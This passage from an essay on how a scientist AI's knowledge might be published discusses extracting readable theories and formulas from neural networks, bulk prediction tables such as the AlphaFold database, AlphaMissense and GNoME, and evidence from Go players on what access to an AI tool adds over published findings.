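A theory can also be explicit without being readable. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called NEO that learns from pairs of observations, such as a picture before and after a change. For each pair, NEO looks for a short program that turns one into the other, for example by rotating a shape, moving it down and painting it. In tests, programs inferred from one pair also worked on different starting pictures, and NEO could combine familiar steps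 into longer programs than any in its training.

However, each step in these programs is an arbitrary symbol whose meaning comes from the neural network that carries it out, so a printed program might look like "symbol 4, symbol 9, symbol 2". Readers could work out that symbol 4 means "rotate" by running it on a few pictures, but they would need the network. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by having the scientist AI state its theories in ordinary language or mathematics, but the AI may then overlook useful concepts that people have no words for.

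### Formulas extracted from neural networks

Physicists have tested how much of a network's knowledge can be written as a formula. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used a type of network that treats a system as a set of objects and calculates a message between each pair. In a simulation of planets, a message can represent a force. They trained the network to predict how the objects accelerate, and penalised it for using more numbers in its messages than it needed. Then they used a search program to combine simple operations, such as addition and division, into formulas that matched the messages.

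The search recovered the correct force law for several simulated systems, including springs and an inverse-square attraction like gravity. It sometimes failed, especially when the messages were not compact. Without pressure to keep them compact, the messages were almost unrelated to the true forces, even though the network had learned from the same data.

A harder test concerned dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict the density of matter around each halo from the masses and positions of its neighbours. In a simulation with 215,854 halos, the extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula the researchers had designed by hand. Cranmer and colleagues then repeated the training without the densest fifth of the halos.

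| Average error | Halos included in training | Densest halos, left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

On halos like those in the training data, the formula's error was 28% larger than the network's, so some of the network's knowledge had been lost. On unfamiliar halos, the formula's error was 37% smaller than the network's. The second result is good evidence for publishing theories, because outsiders often want to apply a finding to cases unlike those in the original data. But a formula is not a full explanation. Cranmer and colleagues could see why nearer halos should matter more, but left other parts of their formula to be interpreted in later work.

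Later work has made the method easier to use, but it is still not reliable everywhere. *SymTorch* (2026) describes a software package that records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, offers a choice of formulas from simple to accurate, and replaces that part with the chosen formula. The hybrid matches the original network on some tasks. In one test on a chaotic system, the formulas predicted better than the network they came from.

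Sometimes the model has not learned a law that could be extracted. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits and then had it predict the forces. A search for a formula to match its predictions produced a different law of gravitation for each sample of data, and none was right. The same search found the correct law when applied to a comparison model given the true positions, velocities and masses, so the problem was what the transformer had learned.

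*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) gives a likely reason. A transformer given a long stretch of an orbit learns to fit an ellipse to it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. If it's given only the last two positions, it can't fit an ellipse and learns something close to Newton's account, in which the force determines the next position. Even then it doesn't write down Newton's equations. The researchers had to look for the force in the network's internal numbers, and they already knew what they were looking for.

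These results suggest that developers should design systems from the start to produce readable theories, as Bengio and colleagues plan to do. *Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) describes a network built this way to forecast whether a planetary system will stay stable. The equations extracted from the network work better than it does outside the training data, so astronomers can use them instead. According to the paper, finding the right vocabulary, as Newton did with the concept of force, matters as much as finding the equation, and the method does not replace expertise in the field. All these successes come from physics, where a few variables often explain a great deal, so they are weaker evidence that the approach would work for liver disease.

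### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

One test comes from chess, which has no short formula for good play. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that people did not have, and to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

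Researchers looked for candidate ideas in the form of directions in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated the plans it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a candidate only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero with a few examples, which ruled out 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27% of the rest because they could explain those about as well using human games as using AlphaZero's own. Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained, although many of the rejected ones were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

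Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' overall score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The study was small and had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from learning to expect strange moves. Still, the players were already among the best in the world, so it is striking that they seem to have learned anything new from a few hours with a program's solutions.

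The grandmasters learned only from examples. The method doesn't produce written descriptions, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the ideas. One idea was to provoke a small weakness near the opponent's king in order to sacrifice the queen four moves later. A player who read that description would still not know when to try it. An operator that wanted to publish this kind of knowledge would do better to include worked cases than to write a longer theory.

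Schut and colleagues released all the puzzles but not AlphaZero's code or games, which are proprietary. Readers can therefore study the same examples as the grandmasters, but can't run AlphaZero on a new position. The grandmasters still missed more than half of the final puzzles, so they did not gain most of the program's advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would require access to the program.

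The result partly supports the hope behind microscope AI, that people can learn from a network by inspecting it. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of neural networks, told Wiblin in July 2025 that these systems are probably too complex and messy to understand completely. But he thought partial understanding was still valuable, and counted the chess study among the field's successes.

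### Thousands of readable theories

Language models already write theories in plain English, and researchers have measured how well some of them hold up. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes THEORIZER, a system that searches for up to 100 papers on a question, extracts their results and proposes theories to explain them. Each theory contains one or more laws, the conditions under which they should hold and the evidence for them. The researchers generated 2,856 theories about AI and language processing, some from the papers and some from the language model's memory alone.

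The theories were generated using only knowledge available up to June 2025, then tested by comparing their predictions with 4,554 papers from the following six months. The instructions were to produce accurate theories in some runs and novel ones in others.

| | Aiming for accuracy | Aiming for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of later evidence in favour, theories from papers | 90% | 61% |
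| The same, theories from memory | 88% | 34% |
| Share of laws that any later paper tested, theories from papers | 51% | 16% |
| The same, theories from memory | 45% | 4% |

The 90% is impressive but calls for some caution, because another language model judged whether each paper supported a prediction, and researchers often don't publish failed experiments, which would have counted against the theories. The accurate theories were also less original: in a sample of 100 laws from each group that used papers, the judge found a new effect in only 36% of those aimed at accuracy, compared with 90% of those aimed at novelty. A scientist AI would be most valuable for proposing something new, but about 40% of the evidence went against the theories aimed at novelty, and most of their laws remained untested.

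The model that wrote the theories was also too confident in the novel ones. On average, it gave those based on papers a 76% chance of being true, but they received 61% support. For those from memory, the figures were 67% and 34%. Some untested predictions may yet prove right, but a reader who weighted the new theories by the model's own estimates would probably have trusted them too much. A scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by learning a proper posterior. If it succeeded, its estimates could be as useful to readers as its theories, since people can already generate thousands of plausible theories and mainly need to know which to believe.

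Readers can't easily judge how much of the model's knowledge a theory captures by reading it. In the study by Li and colleagues, the language models' theories had more causes and more steps than the scientists' theories, and independent raters who didn't know which were which scored them higher. But the more complex theories did not predict more accurately. An operator could therefore help readers by publishing the track record of its past theories alongside new ones.

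### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics is the exception, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct before anyone understands it. The clearest example is the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

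Someone who read the proof for eight hours every working day, at ten seconds a line, would need more than 23 years to finish it. But it was useful immediately, because mathematicians had spent decades proving theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". They could now drop that condition without reading the proof, even if nobody understood it.

Length matters a great deal to a reader who wants to learn how the proof works. On November 25 a version appeared with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at the same speed would take about five weeks. Most of the first version's length was therefore unnecessary, and an operator could help its readers a great deal by shortening its results before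 publishing them. Even so, a reader who had checked every line might not be able to say what the main idea was or whether it would help with another problem.

Doctors have no such check for a theory of disease. They would have to follow the argument that mould causes the illness or wait until enough of the theory's predictions had come true. If the theory were as long as the first proof, they would have to wait or ask the operator to run the model for them.

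## Publishing answers in bulk: proteins, gene variants and crystals

If an operator can guess what people will want to know, it can ask the model those questions in advance and publish the answers in bulk as a table. Readers can then use the answers without having the model or knowing how to work out a theory's consequences.

For the farming district, the operator might calculate how fast the mould grows at 20 temperatures and 20 moisture levels in five kinds of grain. The 2,000 answers would fit in a booklet, and a farmer with a thermometer and a moisture meter could look up the growth rate for her own store. The operator couldn't do the same for her risk of liver disease, which depends on too many facts about her. A table works when the operator can list the questions in advance, there are few enough to answer them all, and the answers don't require data that only the asker has. Google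 DeepMind's published tables for proteins, gene variants and crystals meet these conditions to different degrees.

### The AlphaFold database

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment is slow and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Reading the order of the amino acids from DNA is cheap, so biologists had hundreds of millions of sequences but knew the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them. UniProt, the public catalogue of protein sequences, was therefore already a list of questions to answer.

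In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) opened a free database with about 365,000 protein shapes predicted by AlphaFold 2. A year later it had more than 200 million. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) lists what the database left out, including all viral proteins, chains with non-standard amino acids, and most chains of more than 1,280 amino acids.

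Each entry gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. A score above 90 usually means the prediction is accurate enough to study where another molecule might attach. A score below 50 suggests that that part of the protein has no fixed shape. Readers can therefore see which parts of an answer to trust without querying the model. A numerical bug made about 4% of the 2022 predictions inaccurate, more than eight million. These had low scores, so careful readers had some warning during the four months before the database replaced them.

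*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports 4.5 million visitors to the database's website and more than 18,000 downloads of archives covering whole species. Four months later, *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* (European Molecular Biology Laboratory) gave a figure of 3.4 million users, so the count evidently depends on the method. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million users were in low- and middle-income countries.

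To see how people used the predictions, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose shapes experimenters had already solved with proteins whose shapes first appeared in the database. After the release, papers about the previously unsolved proteins increased by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by more than 35% by 2024, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of the study. These papers covered topics such as a protein's function or its role in disease, not its shape. Early drug research on the same proteins did not detectably increase. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first have to establish that a protein matters in a disease, which its shape alone doesn't show.

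The table also went out of date. The 2022 release used sequences from April 2021. *The AlphaFold Database Ages* reported that by June 2025, 631 of the release's 20,504 full-length human entries conflicted with UniProt. The database caught up only in autumn 2025, when it added 66 million entries and removed 39 million, nearly a fifth of the old ones, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. The removals followed changes in UniProt and don't mean the predictions were wrong, but they show how much a list of questions, in this case protein sequences, can change in a few years.

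### What the open program added

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code at the same time as the first table, so it is hard to tell which did more. *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) estimates that 218,000 papers use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, and that researchers who build on it submit 45% to 49% more experimental structures. These estimates don't separate the code from the table, because they rely on citations of three papers, which cover the program, an extension for groups of proteins, and the database. Hill and Stein's comparison comes closer to isolating the table's effect, although biologists could also have run the program on proteins in the table.

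The program's separate contribution is clearest for questions that the table didn't cover. UVA Research Computing's *Protein Structure Database*, a guide for university researchers, recommends running the program for engineered proteins, proteins joined from parts of others, and proteins translated from newly recognised genes. Many people ran it through simpler versions. *ColabFold* (Mirdita, Schütze and colleagues, 2022) combined AlphaFold 2 with a much faster search for related sequences, so one server with a single graphics processor could predict almost 1,000 shapes a day. Another public server, run by the makers of the Phenix software for structural biologists, has completed about 167,000 jobs.

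A study of fertilisation shows why they needed it. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had found a protein on zebrafish eggs, called Bouncer, that is essential for fertilisation, but she didn't know how it recognised sperm. Her team used the version of AlphaFold that models groups of proteins to look for sperm proteins that fit together. It predicted that three of them form a unit that binds to Bouncer, and the team's experiments supported this. The table had no entry for the group, only a shape for each protein.

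Outsiders also used the program to update the table and fill gaps in it. Researchers at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital built AlphaSync, which checks UniProt for changed sequences and predicts their shapes again. They found a backlog of 60,000 outdated structures, according to AZoLifeSciences' *AlphaSync Brings Continuous Updates to Global Protein Structure Predictions* (2025). Others used ColabFold to publish about 350,000 shapes of viral proteins, one of the groups missing from the original table. If AlphaFold had been closed, biologists would have had to wait for DeepMind to do both. An operator that wanted to withhold the shapes of viral proteins for safety could not do so by leaving them out of the table while the program was freely available.

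The table was still useful to people who could have run the program. Varadi and colleagues point out that looking up a shape takes seconds, while predicting one can take hours and some skill with scientific software. Sharing the result of a single calculation also saves thousands of laboratories from repeating it.

A large table of published answers can also help outsiders build a substitute for the model. Meta trained ESMFold, a rival program, partly on about 12 million of AlphaFold 2's predictions. DeepMind had already released AlphaFold 2 itself, so this revealed little that was still secret. The operator of a closed scientist AI would have to consider that others could train their own networks on every answer it publishes.

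### Scores for gene variants

With AlphaMissense, DeepMind came closer to publishing a table of answers without the tool that produced them. A *missense variant* is a change in a gene that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Most are harmless, but some cause serious disease, and doctors often can't tell which kind a patient has. In September 2023 DeepMind published a score for every possible single replacement in nearly all human proteins, about 216 million scores.

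About 71 million of these variants can arise from changing a single letter of DNA. AlphaMissense classed 57% of them as likely harmless and 32% as likely to cause disease, and left the other 11% uncertain. DeepMind released the scores and the code but withheld the trained network's weights, the numbers it needs to make predictions. Without them, outsiders couldn't use AlphaMissense to score a new protein.

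A hospital can use the table without sending a patient's genetic data to DeepMind. Each amino acid has only 19 possible replacements, so DeepMind can publish scores for all of them without knowing which one the patient has. The hospital can download the whole table and look up her variant on its own computers. This protects her privacy better than querying a live model, which would reveal the variant to the operator. But because laboratories use their own copies, website visits would be a poor measure of how often doctors rely on the scores.

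The method fails when a patient has two changes in the same protein and their combined effect matters. A protein with 400 amino acids has 400 × 19 = 7,600 possible single replacements, but nearly 29 million pairs of replacements. The score also doesn't show which disease a variant causes or how severe it will be. Clinical guidelines treat such a prediction as one piece of evidence, to be weighed with others such as whether relatives who have the variant are ill. The table covers what is the same for every patient, and the doctor has to work out the rest.

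### Predicted crystals

For proteins and gene variants, the list of things to predict came from nature. In GNoME, a project to find new crystals, DeepMind had to generate the list as well as the answers. The system proposed crystals, for example by swapping elements in known ones, and a neural network estimated their energy. DeepMind then checked the most promising candidates with density functional theory and used the results to train the network for the next round.

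A crystal counts as stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other known compounds. *Materials discovery GNoME*, a summary of the project, reports 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with earlier records. When the new crystals were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. DeepMind released roughly this set in November 2023. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable crystals, so the predictions were better than guesses.

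The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the list of 384,870 compositions and wrote that they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds", although they expected the list to contain some, according to 404 Media's *Google says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*. They also objected to calling the entries materials, a word they reserve for substances with some demonstrated use. Nature reported that more than 18,000 entries, about 5%, contain extremely scarce radioactive elements such as promethium.

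Another criticism was that many entries put two kinds of metal atom in fixed positions, when in a real crystal the two would probably be mixed at random. Cheetham and Seshadri explain this in a passage quoted in The Stack's *Scant evidence*. Such an entry can look new to a computer when it is a more ordered version of a known compound. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Register that the company stood by all its claims, in a statement that Silicon Republic repeated.

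Much of the dispute arises because DeepMind answered a different question from the one chemists would ask. GNoME estimates whether a crystal is stable. A battery engineer wants to know whether it conducts ions, can be made at a reasonable price, and stays intact in damp air. Stability is necessary for most uses, so the table can narrow a search, but the engineer still has to do most of the work. The protein database had an easier task, because each entry described a molecule that biologists already had reason to believe existed and whose shape they had wanted to know for decades.

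### AlphaFold 3 and its closed successor

In May 2024 DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published AlphaFold 3 in Nature. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including most drugs. This time DeepMind didn't release the program. Researchers could use a web server for non-commercial work, limited to ten predictions a day, according to the GGR Newsletter.

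The server also restricted inputs. Scientists could enter their own proteins but not their own drug candidates, because it accepted only a short list of common small molecules. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, this prevented them from predicting how proteins would behave in the presence of potential drugs. For drug chemists, such predictions were the new model's most valuable use.

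Within a week, a group of scientists sent Nature a letter of protest. They "were disappointed with the lack of code, or even executables", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). Without a program, they could neither test the paper's claims properly nor make predictions in large numbers. Nature's own policy required authors to make their code promptly available to readers. More than 1,000 scientists eventually signed the letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*.

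The reasons for the restriction were disputed. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to suggest that biosecurity was one of them, but DeepMind never explicitly gave that reason, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. DeepMind said it wanted to balance access for researchers against its commercial interests, since Isomorphic was using the model to develop drugs. With a closed scientist AI, a chemist whose query the server refuses might likewise not be able to tell whether the limit is there to prevent poisonings or to protect revenue.

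DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code on November 11, 2024. Goddard (2024) wrote that day, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, that the code was for non-commercial use only and that users had to apply for the weights and wait two or three days for approval. Data Phoenix's *Google DeepMind has made the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 available* adds that applicants needed an academic affiliation and that DeepMind could refuse them.

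By then other groups had begun building their own versions. The paper described the method in detail, and the experimental structures needed for training were mostly public. The Chinese company Baidu released a model based on AlphaFold 3 in August, the startup Chai Discovery followed in September, and researchers at MIT published Boltz-1 in November with no restriction on commercial use. Such models have since come close to matching AlphaFold 3, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Boltz-2, released in 2025, also predicts how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein.

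DeepMind's restrictions therefore gave it a lead of only months. A scientist AI would probably be much harder to copy, but an operator that publishes its theories and a full account of how it built the model should expect others to try.

Isomorphic published much less about its next system. In February 2026 it announced the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), which it kept for itself and its partners. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that, in a test of predicting how proteins bind small molecules, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases, which were those least like the training data. It also beat physics simulations at predicting the strength of binding. The 27-page technical report explained little about how to reproduce the results. "We know nothing of the details," Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is developing open versions of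 AlphaFold, told Nature. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, saw the results as a new standard to match and thought that better use of existing data would bring many improvements.

Isomorphic has given outsiders neither a theory nor a table of results from IsoDDE, although a useful table of the pockets where drugs might attach to human proteins would take little computing time. The system can find these pockets in seconds from a protein's sequence alone. At ten seconds each, one machine could process the roughly 20,000 human proteins in a little over two days. Isomorphic has a commercial reason to keep such results private. It has deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis, and in May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion from investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026).

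### How quickly the list of questions grows

Proteins usually work in groups, and some take their proper shape only next to a partner. For one slime mould protein, AlphaFold's average confidence is 51 when it predicts the protein alone and 86 when it predicts two copies together. *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures* (Han, Tsenkov and colleagues) describes an attempt to add such pairs to the database, where they began to appear in March 2026.

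Han and colleagues predicted structures for about 31 million protein pairs, of which 23.4 million were two copies of the same protein and 7.6 million were two different proteins. They used proteins that experimenters had already studied to set a confidence threshold for publishing predictions in the main database. In that test, 86% of the predictions above the threshold were real pairs, but the threshold missed about a third of the real ones. About 1.75 million same-protein pairs passed and went into the database. Only 57,000 mixed pairs passed, fewer than 1%, and the researchers held them back because the threshold seemed to favour mixed pairs that resembled same-protein ones.

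These 31 million pairs are a minute fraction of those that could exist. The number of pairs among *n* different proteins is

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

which for 200 million proteins is about 2 × 10^16, or 100 million times as many as there are proteins. EMBL estimates that recreating the new predictions would take 17 million hours on a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models. That is about half an hour for each pair. The table applies the same half hour to other lists, on a cluster of 100,000 processors. The figure of 10 billion drug molecules is roughly what chemical suppliers offer to make to order.

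| List of questions | Number of entries | Time on 100,000 processors |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of human proteins | 2 × 10^8 | 6 weeks |
| Every group of three human proteins | 1.3 × 10^12 | 760 years |
| Every human protein with each of 10 billion drug molecules | 2 × 10^14 | 114,000 years |
| Every pair among 200 million proteins | 2 × 10^16 | 11 million years |

Bulk publication looks feasible for the first row, all pairs of human proteins. The table would be about as long as the present database, and a large company could afford to compute it. The last row exaggerates the difficulty, because most of its pairs combine proteins from species that never meet. An operator could leave out pairs such as a bean protein with one from a deep-sea worm, and almost nobody would miss them.

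The rows in between are harder to dismiss, because a chemist may want to test any of the 10 billion molecules and can't say beforehand which ones will matter. With programs a thousand times faster, the groups of three would take nine months, but the drug molecules would still take more than a century. Chemists also invent molecules that are in no catalogue. A common estimate puts the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60, which is too many for any table. With a live model, the chemist needs only the few thousand answers her project calls for.

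### Whether a small table could cover most requests

A supporter of bulk answers could reply that the counts above don't matter, because most requests are for a few popular entries, so an operator doesn't need to answer every possible question.

How much it helps to publish the most popular answers depends on how quickly interest falls off. Suppose people might ask about any of the 2 × 10^16 protein pairs, and the operator publishes answers for the 200 million most popular. Suppose too that the number of requests for the pair ranked *k* is proportional to 1/*k*^*s*, a pattern that fits many things people look up, such as words and web pages. A larger *s* means interest is more concentrated on the most popular pairs.

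| Value of *s* | Requests for the 100th pair compared with the first | Share of all requests covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

So the same table could cover nearly all requests or almost none. Records of which entries people open in the AlphaFold database would help show which is closer to the truth for single proteins, but the published usage figures are totals.

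Research papers give some indirect evidence. Hill and Stein studied about 570,000 proteins that UniProt's curators had selected as especially relevant. Between 2017 and 2024, only 14% were linked to a paper about anything other than their structure, and only 1% to a published measurement of whether a drug-like molecule binds to them. By this measure, a table of about 80,000 proteins would have covered all of those papers, and a table of fewer than 6,000 all of the binding measurements.

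However, people can have many questions about the few proteins that interest them. The serotonin transporter, on which many antidepressants act, is one of the most studied drug targets. Hill and Stein count 16,113 binding measurements for this protein, made in 963 experiments on many different molecules. A table with one entry per protein would include the transporter but wouldn't answer the question behind any of those measurements.

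Past papers also show what people studied when some answers were missing, which may differ from what they wanted to know. If DeepMind had published only the proteins that were popular in 2020, it would have left out many of those on which research grew fastest afterwards. However, Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that good AlphaFold 2 predictions raised the number of experimental structures by 41% but raised follow-up work on proteins already studied by 64%, so experimenters moved closer to existing knowledge. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found instead that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 produced more unusual structures. The studies measure novelty differently, so it remains uncertain whether publishing answers in bulk spreads interest more widely or concentrates it further.

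Use of the AlphaFold Server, which runs AlphaFold 3, gives some idea of the demand for predictions made to order. By November 2025 it had made more than 8 million predictions for thousands of researchers, according to Hassabis and colleagues, while more than 3 million people had used the database. The server had far fewer users, but they probably requested hundreds of predictions each. A published database may therefore be enough for most people who want a prediction, but not for the specialists who request the most.

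A table can also help with questions it doesn't contain, if it has a similar enough entry. The AlphaFold database lets users search for proteins with similar sequences. Researchers have also sorted its 214 million shapes into about 2.3 million groups of two or more similar structures, leaving out fragments and shapes with no close match. Someone with a newly found protein can often learn its general shape from a similar one in the database. This works less well when small differences matter, such as when a patient's protein differs from the listed one by a single amino acid, or when a chemist is deciding which of two nearly identical molecules to make.

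## What happened when findings were published with and without the tool

AlphaFold 2's table and program came out together, so their effects are hard to separate. In a few other cases, the findings were published some time before people could use the tool, or the tool became easier to get while the published findings stayed the same. Researchers have used these cases to estimate what access to the tool adds.

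### Go before and after the open programs

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind published the games and a paper on AlphaGo's methods, and in May 2017 it added 50 games AlphaGo had played against itself, but it never released the program. Professionals studied the games and argued over the reasons for AlphaGo's moves. The rules of Go, a very short theory of the game, had always been public, so players gained a record of AlphaGo's moves in positions they had not chosen.

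That changed on October 25, 2017, with the release of Leela Zero, a free program based on DeepMind's published methods. Players could now set up any position and see which moves the program favoured, the chance of winning after each, and how the game was likely to continue. They could also try a move of their own and see how the program would exploit its weaknesses.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used 1.3 million moves from matches between Korean professionals to measure what players learned at each stage. For every move, they calculated

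gap = chance of winning after the program's best move − chance of winning after the player's move

with Leela Zero estimating both chances. If the program's move would give a player a 55% chance and the player's own move gives 52%, the gap is three percentage points. A smaller gap means better play.

Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players had little time to study with AI and no fast computers. Shin and colleagues used players who were serving as a comparison group. The table shows how much more the gap fell among the other players, over each player's first 50 moves in a game. The estimates come from an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), and the ranges are based on its standard errors.

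| Period | What players could study | Extra fall in the gap, in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | AlphaGo's published games | 0.08 | −0.18 to 0.34 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | The same, plus open programs | 0.28 | 0.09 to 0.46 |

The published games appear to have given players about a quarter of the improvement they showed once they had the open programs, but the range for the games is so wide that they may have had no effect, or as much as the programs did later. The study is good evidence that players improved after they could question a program, and much weaker evidence that they had learned little from reading the games. Military service doesn't seem to explain the result, because players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo, showed no significant change compared with others.

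The study also can't separate Leela Zero's effect from that of a teaching tool DeepMind put online so soon afterward, in December 2017. The tool was a table of estimates from AlphaGo, a closed program, for thousands of popular opening sequences.

Shin and colleagues attribute the improvement to seeing the AI's reasoning, not just its moves. But Leela Zero displayed probabilities and likely continuations, not reasons in words, and DeepMind could have published the same information about AlphaGo's games. Researchers selected examples to teach AlphaZero's ideas to the chess grandmasters who studied them, while Go players had to find the lessons in AlphaGo's games themselves. An operator that explained its theories well might teach its readers more than DeepMind did in 2016.

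Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, studied 1,241 professional Go players from several countries before and after February 2017, when an update brought methods like AlphaGo's to Leela, an older free program. Before the update, players' opening moves were on average 2.47 points worse than the program's best. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Players also chose the program's top-rated move more often, which suggests that they had learned from it.

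This study had no group without access, so Choi and colleagues compared players who probably used the programs more with players who probably used them less. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where AlphaGo had attracted less interest. But younger players may also have learned more from AlphaGo's published games, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of studying those games from the effect of using the programs. The timing separates them a little better, because on the fitted trend line, players had made only about a third of their eventual improvement by the time Leela Zero came out.

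The quality of the program mattered too. Crazy Stone, a much weaker program from 2015, did not measurably improve professionals' play. In chess, Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka had found that weak computers could still help players, but only those weaker than the computers. According to Choi and colleagues, the chess study compared players in Western Europe, who could buy chess computers from 1977, with Soviet players, who had to wait until 1989. Soviet players had an excellent chess literature, so the result is some evidence that a tool adds to what people can learn from reading, although chess in the two regions differed in many other ways.

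### What players remembered and what they could have asked

The Go players improved mainly in the opening. Shin and colleagues saw no clear improvement after each player's fiftieth move. The same openings come up often, so players can study them in advance, but by the middle of a game they usually face a position nobody has seen before.

Players may not consult a program during a professional match, so the studies measure only the benefit of what players remembered from earlier sessions. A case of cheating gives some idea of how much more a program helps when a player can consult it during play. A 13-year-old professional later admitted to secretly using a program during an online match in September 2020. Shin and colleagues found that her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.0 points in that match, compared with 2.4 in her other 51 matches. One match is very little evidence, but the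 drop is almost five times the 0.28 points that other players gained from studying with the open programs.

Using a scientist AI is usually closer to cheating at Go, where a player consults the AI during the game. A doctor with a question about a patient would want the model's answer during treatment and would have no reason to do without it. The Go studies therefore probably understate what outsiders would lose if they could only read the AI's published findings.

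Open programs also changed which openings people played. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined standard patterns, the first eight moves in a corner of the board, in professional games from 2003 to 2021. For 15 years the four most popular patterns had made up 8% to 13% of the total. After the open programs arrived, their share rose to as much as 37%. The sum of the squared shares of all patterns, a common measure of concentration, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to a fall from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

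The new patterns were better, and the most popular of them had hardly ever appeared before 2017. Players also spent less time on the opening and more on later moves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), which covers 5.8 million moves since 1950, reports that players made more new moves after 2016 and 2017, and that copying the AI doesn't explain all of their improvement. These findings are compatible because a new opening can spread so widely that it crowds out the old ones. The 2023 study treats AlphaGo and the open programs as a single event, so it can't show which led players to experiment.

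### Cell lines that moved to a public collection

Biologists who want to build on a paper about a line of cancer cells usually need the cells themselves, because they can't test a drug on even a detailed description. Sometimes the cells become easier to get years after the paper is published. Since the paper itself hasn't changed, we can then see what access to the cells adds.

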